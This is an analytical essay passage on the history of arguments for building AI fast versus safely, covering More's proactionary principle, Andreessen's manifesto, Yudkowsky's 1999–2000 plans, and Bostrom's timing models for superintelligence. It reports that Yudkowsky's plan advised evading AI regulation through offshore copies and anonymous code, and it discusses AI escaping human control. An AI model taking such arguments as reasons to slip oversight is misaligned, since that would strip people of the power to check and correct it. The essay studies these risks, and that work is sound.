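In 2004 More turned this attitude into a policy. The Extropy Institute held an online summit whose keynote speakers included Ray Kurzweil and Foresight's Christine Peterson. The summit criticised the precautionary principle, a rule in many environmental treaties that allows governments to act against a possible harm before scientists are sure of it. A weaker version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, applies only to "serious or irreversible damage" and calls for cost-effective measures. A stronger version, in the Wingspread statement that a group of American environmentalists and scholars drew up later in the decade, covers any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

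In *The Proactionary Principle*, More put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. He asked decision-makers to count the benefits a restriction would prevent, treat natural and man-made risks alike, put proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones, and keep restrictions proportionate to the danger. He argued that a strict precautionary rule would have denied people chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

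A hypothetical heart drug shows the difference. It would save 10,000 lives a year, but it has a 1-in-20 chance of a hidden side effect that would kill 30,000 people before doctors noticed. Another two-year trial would settle whether it is safe. If it is, 20,000 people whom the drug would have saved will die during the trial. Since there is a 95% chance that the drug is safe, waiting would lead to an average of 19,000 deaths, compared with 1,500 from releasing it now.

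Under More's principle, the regulator would have to justify the trial and would probably fail. Under the Wingspread rule, the company would have to show that the drug was safe, and the sentences More quotes do not require anyone to count the patients who would die in the meantime. The full statement calls for examining the alternatives, including doing nothing, but More leaves that out. The Rio version could support either result, because a trial that leads to so many deaths is hardly cost-effective.

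More was right that delay can kill, and that a rule which ignores this will sometimes do great harm. The strongest form of precaution defeats itself, because withholding a drug can also threaten people's health. But he made his opponents look more extreme than most of them were. One version of precaution he attacked would ban every new technology until science had proved it harmless, and he didn't name anyone who had proposed it. In practice, regulators often combine precaution with concern about the harm delay can do. American law makes drug companies prove that their products are safe and effective, but in 1992, after protests by AIDS patients, regulators created a faster route to approval for drugs against deadly diseases, with further trials afterward.

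The answer changes if the product is an AI model. Suppose the model would also save 10,000 lives a year, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a fault that would kill everyone, which two years of testing would reveal. About 20,000 people would die because of the wait. Releasing the model now would kill eight million on average, 400 times as many.

More's principle gives no clear answer in this case. Decision-makers who follow it should choose the measure with the highest expected value and worry more about irreversible harms, which favours waiting. But they should also consider restrictions only when a harm is both severe and significantly probable, and put immediate threats before distant ones. Someone who thought 1 in 1,000 too small or too speculative could use those clauses to justify releasing the model. More also recommended "learning by acting", which works for a drug that doctors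 can withdraw but not for a mistake that kills everyone.

Holbrook and Briggle (2013) point out in *Knowing and acting* that people's views on how much to find out before acting tend to depend on whether they stand to gain or lose. Their example is a fossil-fuel company that profits from acting early while other people drink the water it may pollute. An AI company is in a similar position because it collects much of the profit from an early release but bears only a small part of the risk.

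### Andreessen's manifesto

More kept revising the principle, and a later version, the Extropy Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, told decision-makers to set a time for reconsidering each decision. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, took up the idea on his blog, The Technium, and stressed that doing nothing has downsides too. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a much cruder version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He co-founded the browser company Netscape in the 1990s, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI.

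Fortune (2023) quotes the claim in Marc Andreessen's manifesto that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". Fortune asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and why Andreessen hadn't counted the lives that AI might end. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he could have made a powerful case about the risks of delay if he hadn't gone on to list his enemies, which included existential risk, trust and safety, risk management, the precautionary principle and "the limits of growth", an idea the space-colony movement had opposed long before.

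The manifesto dropped More's qualifications. More had wanted decision-makers to weigh a technology's dangers against its benefits, and in 2006 he recommended industry standards, self-regulation and public report cards as alternatives to restriction. The manifesto treated risk management itself as part of a campaign against technology. It also claimed that opponents of nuclear power had invented the precautionary principle. More was closer to the truth in tracing it to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a principle that German officials had applied to air pollution.

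There is no sign that Andreessen took the argument from More. More is not on the list of "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto, although Brand, Kelly and leading supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, are. The list also includes the economists Julian Simon and David Friedman, whose books were on More's reading list in 1996. Two libertarians who had read the same books could easily have reached similar conclusions independently.

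The argument about delay was prominent in American AI policy disputes in 2025. Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Republicans in Congress then tried to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Andreessen's firm supported a single federal standard and helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that announced more than $100 million for the 2026 elections.

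Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto on their firm's podcast, and the firm re-released the episode on 1 January 2026. None of this shows that the manifesto changed any votes. Investors in AI would have had a financial reason to oppose these laws even without it.

### Security on the early internet

The internet is the technology these people knew best, and its history is a good test of whether builders can safely put off dealing with the dangers. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists the goals behind the rules that computers use to exchange data online. Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, had helped design those rules. The most important of his seven secondary goals was that communication should continue when parts of the network failed. The others, in order of importance, were support for different services, support for different networks,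 distributed management, low cost, easy connection and, last, keeping account of who used what. He stressed that a different order would have produced a different network.

The word "security" does not appear in the list. In comments added in 2013, Clark called this "somewhat odd" and had trouble reconstructing what the designers had been thinking. He noted that even the first goal gave no hint that someone might cause the failures on purpose. When he drew up a list for a new internet in about 2008, he put security first.

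The paper came out in August 1988. That November Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spread from one computer to another by guessing passwords and using flaws in common software. It kept reinfecting the same machines until many were too slow to use. By a common but rough estimate, it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the flaws were in programs on individual computers, so more secure network rules would not necessarily have stopped the worm. But it showed that a single user could do great damage, a risk missing from Clark's list.

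Vint Cerf, who designed the original rules with Robert Kahn, has given two explanations for the lack of security. The first is haste. "I wanted to get it built and tested," he said in an interview, according to The Herald's *Internet born with two big flaws, says founding “father” Cerf*. The second is secrecy. *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start* (Leyden, 2014) reports that engineers had wanted to include encryption, but practical methods were not public until 1977. Cerf had access to suitable tools in the mid-1970s through a classified National Security Agency (NSA) project but could not share them with his colleagues, according to Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*. Both explanations can be true, since an engineer in a hurry is unlikely to wait for a tool that the government is keeping secret.

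The equipment was also limited. According to Cerf and Aboba, researchers who wanted to send speech over the network had to compress it from 64,000 bits per second to 1,800. Encrypting everything would have added to the load on slow machines. The military sponsor mattered too. One demonstration sent data on a 94,000-mile round trip instead of 800 miles directly because the Defense Department was paying and wanted to see something like a battlefield. Clark also bases his ranking on the military's needs, since an army at war cares more about keeping its network running than about who is using it. The early users mostly knew one another. In eWeek's *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future*, Cerf said the threat changed when the public arrived and brought "a lot of bad guys" with it.

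Libertarian ideology explains very little of why the internet's designers put security off. The main design work was over by the early 1980s, before *Extropy* or Barlow's *Declaration* existed, and the designers were working for the military. They did want protocols that nobody could patent or control, but Cerf told Scientific American that the purpose was to remove any excuse for not adopting them. Ordinary pressures were enough to make careful engineers delay security, and the same pressures would affect people building AI whatever they believed about the future.

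If anything, the government made the internet less secure. Corrigan-Gibbs's *Keeping Secrets* describes how the NSA fought in the 1970s to stop academics from publishing encryption research. In the 1990s, export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so Netscape had to give its foreign customers a weak version. In July 1995, Hal Finney, an Extropian who had taken up cryptography, published a challenge to break that version. A French researcher, Damien Doligez, succeeded the next month after about eight days of computing.

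People who lived through this had good reason to distrust regulators. They had also seen the internet succeed even though its makers left security until later. Netscape and others added encryption to the web once people wanted to shop there. But these repairs were possible only because no single failure destroyed the internet. Fraud, theft and worms were expensive, but engineers could keep fixing the weaknesses, as they still do decades later. They might not have that chance if an AI escaped human control.

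### The cypherpunks

The cypherpunks shared the Extropians' outlook but worked on security from the start. Eric Hughes, Tim May and John Gilmore founded the group in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1992 to spread encryption and protect people from surveillance. Keep and Douglas note in *The Origin of Tech Species* that its mailing list shared many members with the Extropians list. They read the slogan "cypherpunks write code" as a licence to build first and worry about the consequences later, if at all. This is unfair to Hughes, who wrote in 1993 that somebody had to write software to defend privacy. Keep and Douglas also credit the list with the privacy tools PGP and Tor. But Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an email encryption program, a year before the list began, and the US Naval Research Laboratory developed the method behind Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from.

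The cypherpunks' own record is still impressive. Members wrote remailers, programs that strip the sender's name from an email and pass it on. They campaigned against the Clipper chip, a 1993 government design that would have encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. In 1998 Gilmore led an Electronic Frontier Foundation project that built a machine for less than $250,000 and used it to break the government's standard cipher, which officials had insisted was safe enough, in 56 hours. Much of this was unpaid work to protect people from a danger most of them had not noticed.

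The cypherpunks designed their protections almost entirely against governments. Timothy May's 1988 *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* predicted that anonymous markets would also help criminals and even allow people to pay for assassinations, but he thought this would not stop the technology and welcomed it anyway. His politics seem to have influenced which threats he thought worth preventing. A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that encryption is good at keeping secrets from governments but does little to stop a hired killer. But the cypherpunks had chosen encryption partly because they wanted a weapon against the state. People with the same outlook who turned to AI might worry about a government monopoly on it long before they worried about a system that nobody could control.

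## The argument for building AI quickly to avoid another extinction

Some early enthusiasts wanted AI quickly because they feared that something else would cause human extinction. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which was Good's term for a superintelligence. The abstract contains no argument for this claim and goes straight on to how such a machine might work.

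Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traces Good's argument to his life. Good had broken German codes at Bletchley Park alongside Alan Turing, using some of the first electronic computers. Barrat infers, partly from talks with Good's friends, that because machines had helped to save the country once, Good thought cleverer ones might deal with the arms race. The inference fits the date of Good's paper, which he wrote a few years after the Cuban missile crisis. Good also expected the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines to be short, and thought that doubling the cost would probably be enough.

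Good's condition was that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it, which left the hardest part of the safety problem to the machine. Later Good wanted people to work on the problem themselves, and in 1970 hoped they would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. In 1982 Good sketched a machine that would derive general theories of ethics from many examples of behaviour that people call ethical. None of these proposals settled what to do if the machine was ready before the safeguards.

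By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a short third-person autobiography for a computing award, he wrote that he suspected the word "survival" in the 1965 sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not stop the machines from taking over, and wrote, "He thinks we are lemmings" (also quoted in the New Statesman, 2023). Rivalry between states, which had probably been a reason to build the machine in 1965, now led him to expect disaster. Nobody read the autobiography out at the ceremony, so it had no chance to influence the Extropians, who were by then having the same argument about nanotechnology.

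### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, announced on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky called AI the best way to reach the singularity and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote.

He set the deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. He thought uploading was too far behind to catch up with nanotechnology, but that AI was fairly easy to speed up with money and programmers. So he aimed to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

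Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to rush into military nanotechnology and use it for blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war unlikely, and that nanoweapons would lack them. He admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. In one of the papers he found convincing, Gubrud had warned about advanced AI as well as nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky took the danger of nanotechnology as a reason to build advanced AI sooner.

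Some list members would have preferred to make people smarter first. Yudkowsky's answer, as Xiaoguang Li summarised it for the list in October 1999, was that upgraded humans would be no more likely to be benevolent than minds designed from scratch, and that they would arrive too late.

The plan had fallbacks in case nanotechnology came first. Yudkowsky suggested designing "survival stations" in space, much like O'Neill's colonies but meant as lifeboats. He also wanted an AI design ready to run on the very fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. After a nuclear war, survivors in Australia might need a record of what people had learned about AI, so they could do better in the next race.

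Much of the document is about money and politics. He guessed that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, and he hoped that most of the money would eventually come from Silicon Valley millionaires. He had already told the Extropians list that being a Singularitarian was, for now, "about money".

He wanted to publicize the full message to internet tycoons and programmers, and a milder one to science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired*. He thought the easiest path to the singularity would require "no interference from politicians" and opponents who were worried about something else. He doubted that the idea would stay quiet for long, so he thought supporters should spread favourable ideas first and find ways to counter or corrupt hostile ones.

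Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, described the ideal outcome hour by hour. On 8 January 2008, the Singularity Institute would start its AI on spare computers around the world, after a jargon-filled press release that did not mention the singularity. By nine in the morning the program would be rewriting itself, by eleven its assemblers would be spreading through the atmosphere, and by two in the afternoon the singularity would be over, with "no time to panic." The timeline includes no step for checking the AI's goals.

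*The Plan* also told supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, and to evade it if it passed. It advised them to keep copies of their work offshore and said they might have to move the project to Australia or even China. If a government banned all AI research, which *The Plan* considered unlikely in the United States, programmers could go underground and submit code anonymously through PGP, the cypherpunks' defence against governments.

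Yudkowsky did care about some other harms, and wanted to avoid speeding up uses of AI that would cause mass unemployment. But his hostility to regulators follows from his premises that delay makes extinction more likely and that scrutiny can't make the AI any safer, which together imply that a regulator can only do damage.

### The "70%" forecast

Two versions of Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast are in circulation. In one, he thought nanotechnology had at least a 70% chance of causing human extinction. In the other, reported by Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, he saw a more than 70% chance that molecular nanotechnology would be developed between 2003 and 2015, with everyone's death as the default result.

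The first version seems to come from subtraction. In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He expected a nanotechnological war before 2015 and, realistically, a seed AI in 2020. That leaves at least a 70% chance of failure, but he didn't say that nanotechnology accounted for all of it. Four months later he put the chance that a superintelligence would be benevolent at 50%. If "making it" included surviving the AI, dividing 30% by 50% gives humanity a 60% chance of reaching AI, and so about a 40% chance of destroying itself first. If "making it" only meant reaching the singularity, nearly all of the 70% came from nanotechnology and war.

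The website credits its version to Garfinkel (2022), *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. But Garfinkel's passage on nanotechnology quotes a different guess, that it would come "no later than 2010", and doesn't contain the 70% sentence. The number is at least believable, because *The Plan* gives a 65% chance of nanotechnology arriving between 2007 and 2015, and a slightly higher chance for a period that starts four years earlier would fit. The March message, which doesn't include the 70% figure, has the safest wording to rely on.

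### When haste pays

Building AI quickly can be safer than waiting. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, distinguishes risks that people face every year, such as an asteroid strike, from the risk of a one-time event, such as an invention. Whether haste is safer depends on how the yearly risks of waiting compare with the one-time risk of building AI.

Let c be the chance in any one year that something other than AI destroys humanity. Let a be the chance that AI built now would do so, and b the chance that AI would do so if people first spent T years on safety work. If they build now, humanity survives with probability 1 − a. If they wait, it has to get through T dangerous years and then survive the AI as well. Building now is therefore better only if

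1 − a > (1 − c)^T × (1 − b)

Suppose that AI built now has a 40% chance of being fatal and that ten years of safety work would cut this to 10%. Building now gives humanity a 0.60 chance of survival. The chance if it waits depends on c:

| Yearly risk from other causes (c) | Chance of survival after waiting ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.35 | Build now |
| 7% | 0.44 | Build now |
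| 4% | 0.60 | About equal |
| 3% | 0.66 | Wait |
| 0.1% | 0.89 | Wait |

The break-even risk is about 4% a year, which amounts to a one-in-three chance of destruction within the decade. The two readings of Yudkowsky's March message fall on opposite sides of that figure. A 70% chance of destruction between 1999 and 2015 averages about 7% a year, and a 40% chance averages about 3%.

These results depend on some generous assumptions, most importantly that a good AI ends all the other risks. If it doesn't, humanity still faces them after the AI arrives, and the 0.60 is too high. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes the common view that everything depends on alignment, meaning whether AI has acceptable goals, and argues that people should also prepare for the many other disruptions that very capable AI would bring.

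The formula also assumes that people spend the ten years on safety, that the work succeeds, and that no rival builds AI in the meantime. It treats c as independent of AI, although half-finished AI might help someone make a weapon. It also counts only extinction, so a future under a cruel dictator scores the same as a happy one.

People could also decide one year at a time, rather than choosing between building now and waiting a full decade. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe AI by a larger proportion than the year's danger takes away. Even if that danger were 9% a year, waiting would raise the chance of survival from 0.60 to 0.64 if the first year of safety work cut the chance of a fatal AI from 40% to 30%. So even someone who is very frightened of nanotechnology has reason to do the easiest safety work before building AI.

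### What went wrong

Yudkowsky's estimate of c appears to have been far too high. Humanity's survival is weak evidence of this, because a correct forecast of 70% doom would still leave a 30% chance of survival. Much stronger evidence is that nobody built an assembler of the kind Drexler had described, though *The Plan* gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. Yudkowsky's guess of 2020 for AI has held up much better.

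Yudkowsky had also assumed that precautions would fail. In January 1999 he predicted that nanotechnology's first uses would be "entirely destructive", because researchers at the Foresight Institute or the nanotechnology company Zyvex would naively publish what they knew. Billy Brown, another list member, replied that people at Foresight had thought hard about how to prevent this.

Garfinkel cites the nanotechnology forecast, along with the Singularity Institute's guess that its own AI would surpass humans in about 2008 or 2010, as reasons to be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky's present views on AI risk. Garfinkel acknowledges that the examples are cherry-picked. Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time and has since disavowed his early work, so the examples may be weak evidence of how good his judgment is now. They are more useful for explaining why he acted as he did then. As Garfinkel understands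 it, the fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute.

Yudkowsky's mistake about a is harder to see, because he did not think AI was safe. In July 1999 a list member called den Otter described building a superintelligence and hoping for the best as "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky replied that people "might as well flip a coin" as ask him whether superintelligences would be benevolent, and gave 10% as an extremely pessimistic estimate of the chance that they would be. Den Otter asked whether he would get into a machine that killed its user 90% of the time. Yudkowsky answered that den Otter had offered him nothing better. He gave den Otter's own plan, in which a group of enthusiasts would upload themselves simultaneously, a 1% chance at best.

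He was probably right about den Otter's plan. But he also called the probability of a friendly superintelligence "absolute", meaning that nobody could increase it. In the formula, b then equals a however long people wait, so the two terms cancel out and building now is the better choice whenever c is above zero. Someone who reasoned this way and also believed that humanity must build AI eventually or die would switch on a machine with a 90% chance of killing everyone to avoid ten years of a 0.1% risk.

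Yudkowsky claimed in his message that he knew how to program altruism into an AI. If he did, the danger depended partly on the programmer, which is a reason to doubt that the odds were fixed. He argued, fairly, that slowing AI down could also stop the people studying its motives. But neither he nor den Otter proposed holding back the AI while that work continued.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) changed his view, writing that some of the ways in which an AI's psychology would differ from a human's were "subject to our design decisions". If so, b can be lower than a, and time spent on design has a value that the 1999 argument left out. In December 2004, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. This makes his earlier view sound more certain than the coin-flip of July 1999 does.

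The argument is evidence that hope was not the only thing that drew people to build AI. By his own account, Yudkowsky wanted to build it quickly as a safety measure. In the March message he said that, from an altruistic point of view, he didn't care whether the singularity came now or in ten thousand years, and that he was in a rush only because humanity might destroy itself first.

He also already wanted to work on this project, having decided to devote his life to the singularity when he read Vinge as a boy. People are often easily persuaded that the world needs what they already plan to do. But he had known about nanotechnology since he was eleven, so the order of events doesn't show whether the fear or the enthusiasm came first.

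### Later versions of the argument

Moravec had made a less urgent version of the argument in *Mind Children* in 1988. He accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but thought that a culture that stopped growing would eventually face a virus or asteroid it could not survive. This is a reason to build AI at some point, but little reason to build it this decade, because natural disasters on that scale are so rare that waiting ten years adds almost nothing to the danger.

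Bostrom made a better version of the argument in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, whatever they did first. A superintelligence could help them defend against nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he thought superintelligence should come first. This is a good argument for that order, but it supports building superintelligence quickly only if nanotechnology is also coming soon and more time would do little to make the superintelligence safe.

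In recent years, leaders of AI companies have talked less about nanotechnology and more about disease. Demis Hassabis told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within about a decade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and that people might live twice as long. In a 2025 interview he recalled that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In January 2026 he published a long essay on the dangers of AI but still rejected a halt to its development, largely because others would carry on.

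Their strongest point is that delay leads to deaths, as in the heart-drug example, and about 60 million people die each year. But deaths from disease and ageing do not make humanity extinct, so they are not part of c. Someone who cares only about people now living could replace c with the yearly death rate, about 0.75%. With a and b unchanged, and even if AI would prevent all those deaths, the average person would have a 0.83 chance of survival if AI were built after ten years and a 0.60 chance if it were built now.

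The answer is different for old people. Someone in their mid-seventies has roughly a one-in-three chance of dying within ten years, which is about the point where building now becomes the better choice. Building now is also better for anyone who thinks AI is already fairly safe. If the chance of a fatal AI is 5% now and would still be 4% after ten years' work, a person's chance of survival is 0.95 if AI is built now and 0.89 if it is built later, counting the risk of dying during the wait. So a company head who talks about curing cancer and a critic who wants to slow down may agree about the value of the cure but disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much safer more time would make it.

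Critics also reply that medicine may not need superintelligence. AlphaFold, a program from Hassabis's company, predicts the shapes of proteins and has no plans or goals. Drexler's later proposal for many limited AI services would extend this approach. Progress might be somewhat slower than Amodei hopes, since he is counting on AI that can run whole research programmes, but trials in human patients would take time either way.

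A few technologists still cite other catastrophes as reasons to build AI. Hassabis said in 2018 that he would be pessimistic about the world if something like AI were not on the way, given problems such as climate change. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that the world was going to miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem. But avoiding another danger justifies accepting a risk of extinction only if that danger is of similar size, and climate change could do enormous harm without coming close to killing everyone.

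The philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate such dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). His figures for everything except AI add up to a little under 10% over the next century, or about 0.1% a year, the rate in the bottom row of the table. Much of that comes from engineered pandemics. An AI with an expert's knowledge of viruses could help a small group create one, so a rush to build AI might increase the danger it was supposed to remove.

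## Whether hopes of a cosmic future favour speed or safety

Many techno-utopians valued superintelligence mainly because it might lead to a civilisation spread across the stars, in which far more people would live far better lives. Each year of delay seems to waste a year of that future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how large the waste would be, but argued that it gives utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, almost no reason to hurry.

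### The price of delay

Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it has about 10^13 stars. He used an estimate that computers built around one star with advanced nanotechnology could perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer, so each star could support 10^25 simulated people, and all the stars could support 10^38. If each person lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives. A century contains about three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^29.

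Bostrom offered a lower figure for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible. With 10 billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and every second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives. Milan Ćirković had estimated a much higher figure, at least 10^46 lives per century, by assuming that settlers could use everything the stars now waste. Bostrom wanted a cautious estimate and thought this assumption too generous, because no known technology comes close to making that possible.

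Even the lower figure makes speed look overwhelmingly important. Starting settlement one second sooner would add more than a thousand times as many lives as there were people on Earth in 2003. The argument also works for people who reject a utilitarian view of what makes life good, as long as they add up goods such as friendship or achievement across people and don't discount them for coming later.

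### Why extinction costs more

Delay removes some years from the start of a very long future, whereas extinction removes all of them. Suppose a settled civilisation would last L years and produce about the same amount of good in each. Waiting d years loses d years' worth. Cutting existential risk by an amount p saves, on average, p × L years' worth. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if

d < p × L

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should forget about speed and follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a small share of the future. If the future lasts one billion years, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom put the figure at "over 10 million years" because the future could last longer than a billion years. By the same calculation, a ten-year pause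 is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by as little as one in 100 million.

The comparison depends only on how long the future is and how much the delay reduces the risk. The number of lives per second multiplies both sides of the formula and cancels out, so someone who thinks Bostrom's population figures are a trillion times too high should still agree that a small cut in risk outweighs a long delay.

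Bostrom's conclusion has even changed the meaning of his title. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers discussing the long-term future typically use the phrase for the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly, rather than from settling it late.

Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association five years earlier, so a leading techno-utopian was using the promise of space settlement to argue for safety. Yudkowsky was in a hurry in 1999 because he feared a nanotechnological war, not because he was impatient to settle space. That fear would have given him the same reason to hurry if he had cared only about people on Earth.

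Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compared the dangers of waiting with the risk of launching a superintelligence and was surprised how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". The stars left unused during a delay add almost nothing to this case for speed, because someone who reasons this way is hurrying to avoid another catastrophe and would stop if that danger went away.

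### Premises that reverse the verdict

Bostrom's result depends on humanity eventually becoming safe. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year forever, its expected future would be about 1,000 years instead of a billion. Cutting today's risk by one percentage point would then justify only about ten years' delay. Many enthusiasts expected a good superintelligence or settlements around many stars to end the danger, but Deudney argues that expanding into space would increase it.

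Discounting the future has an even larger effect. At a rate of 3% a year, all future years together are worth about 33 years of the present, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of only about four months. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because it makes one death today as bad as about 19 deaths a century from now.

The most important premise for the early enthusiasts is that possible future people count. Some philosophers instead take a "person-affecting" view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On the version Bostrom considered, extinction is terrible because it kills those now alive, but people who never exist lose nothing. If none of the six billion people alive in 2003 could expect to live long enough to benefit from space settlement, each would lose about 40 years of life in an extinction. Bostrom thought that preventing extinction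 would then be very important, but comparable in importance to fighting poverty and disease.

He thought no one could rule out existing people living that long. Given how badly people forecast technology, he thought it rash to put the chance below about 1%, and anyone who survived might enjoy billions of years of experience. Someone who cared only about existing people would therefore want both speed and safety, and have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

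More's Extropian movement promised both life extension and space settlement, but life extension gives a much better reason for haste. A person who wants humanity to fill the galaxy can wait centuries for that to happen, but one who wants to be there in person cannot, unless cryonics works.

### Bostrom's timing model

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) returned to the question of what existing people should want. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because about 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom left future generations for another paper, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether the world is a simulation.

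His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer life on average when

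(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on how much life the AI adds. If it adds only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33%.

The more useful version lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting costs lives, because ordinary deaths continue until the launch. The best delays include these:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
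|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages in the top row are relative, so a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year becomes 18% after one year. Delays are longest when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate, since waiting achieves little when safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

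If the risk from AI is 20% and falls by 10% a year, launching now gives people an average of 1,120 years of life. The formula for the best launch date gives a wait of eight months if the goal is to maximise that average, but this cuts the risk only to 18.6% and adds less than one year of life. If the only goal is humanity's survival, and other dangers amount to 0.1% a year (roughly Toby Ord's estimate), the same formula gives a wait of about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. This assumes that a good AI would end the other dangers and that nobody else launches one first. The two goals lead to launches about 28 years apart, even with the same beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

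When Bostrom added a 3% discount rate to the model, the best wait in this example lengthened to 2.6 years, but if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. He added that the sick and the poor, like the old, should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose.

He also thought safety research would go fastest once researchers had the finished system to test. This led to his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning move quickly to AGI, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Anyone who accepts this advice has a reason to do capability work now and leave much of the safety work until later.

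A late pause carries risks too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers, month by month, whether a single laboratory should pause. A pause is worthwhile if the extra research removes more danger from later development than the laboratory's existing systems pose in the meantime. In the simplest case the laboratory then resumes at its old pace, but in practice it may have gained computing power and advance faster. Bostrom listed many other ways a pause could fail, such as work moving to less careful countries or a temporary ban becoming permanent, and wrote that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

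### Replies to the timing model

Bostrom's model overstates how many people will die in the early years. It turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of death each year, or about 200 million deaths in the first year for the present population. The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a real rate of about 0.75%. With that rate, the best delay in the 20% example rises from eight months to about eleven years. The correct delay is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still many times longer than Bostrom's.

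The result also changes if people care even a little about future generations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. In the same example, they would also wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6%, and they could still expect to live about 1,008 years.

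Most people probably care to some extent about ordinary things like their children being happy or the world not ending, and Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's model leaves such wishes out. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* makes a similar complaint and adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that people can study the consequences of a choice without first settling who should make it. He also said that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that he was working out its implications because it may be part of a better view.

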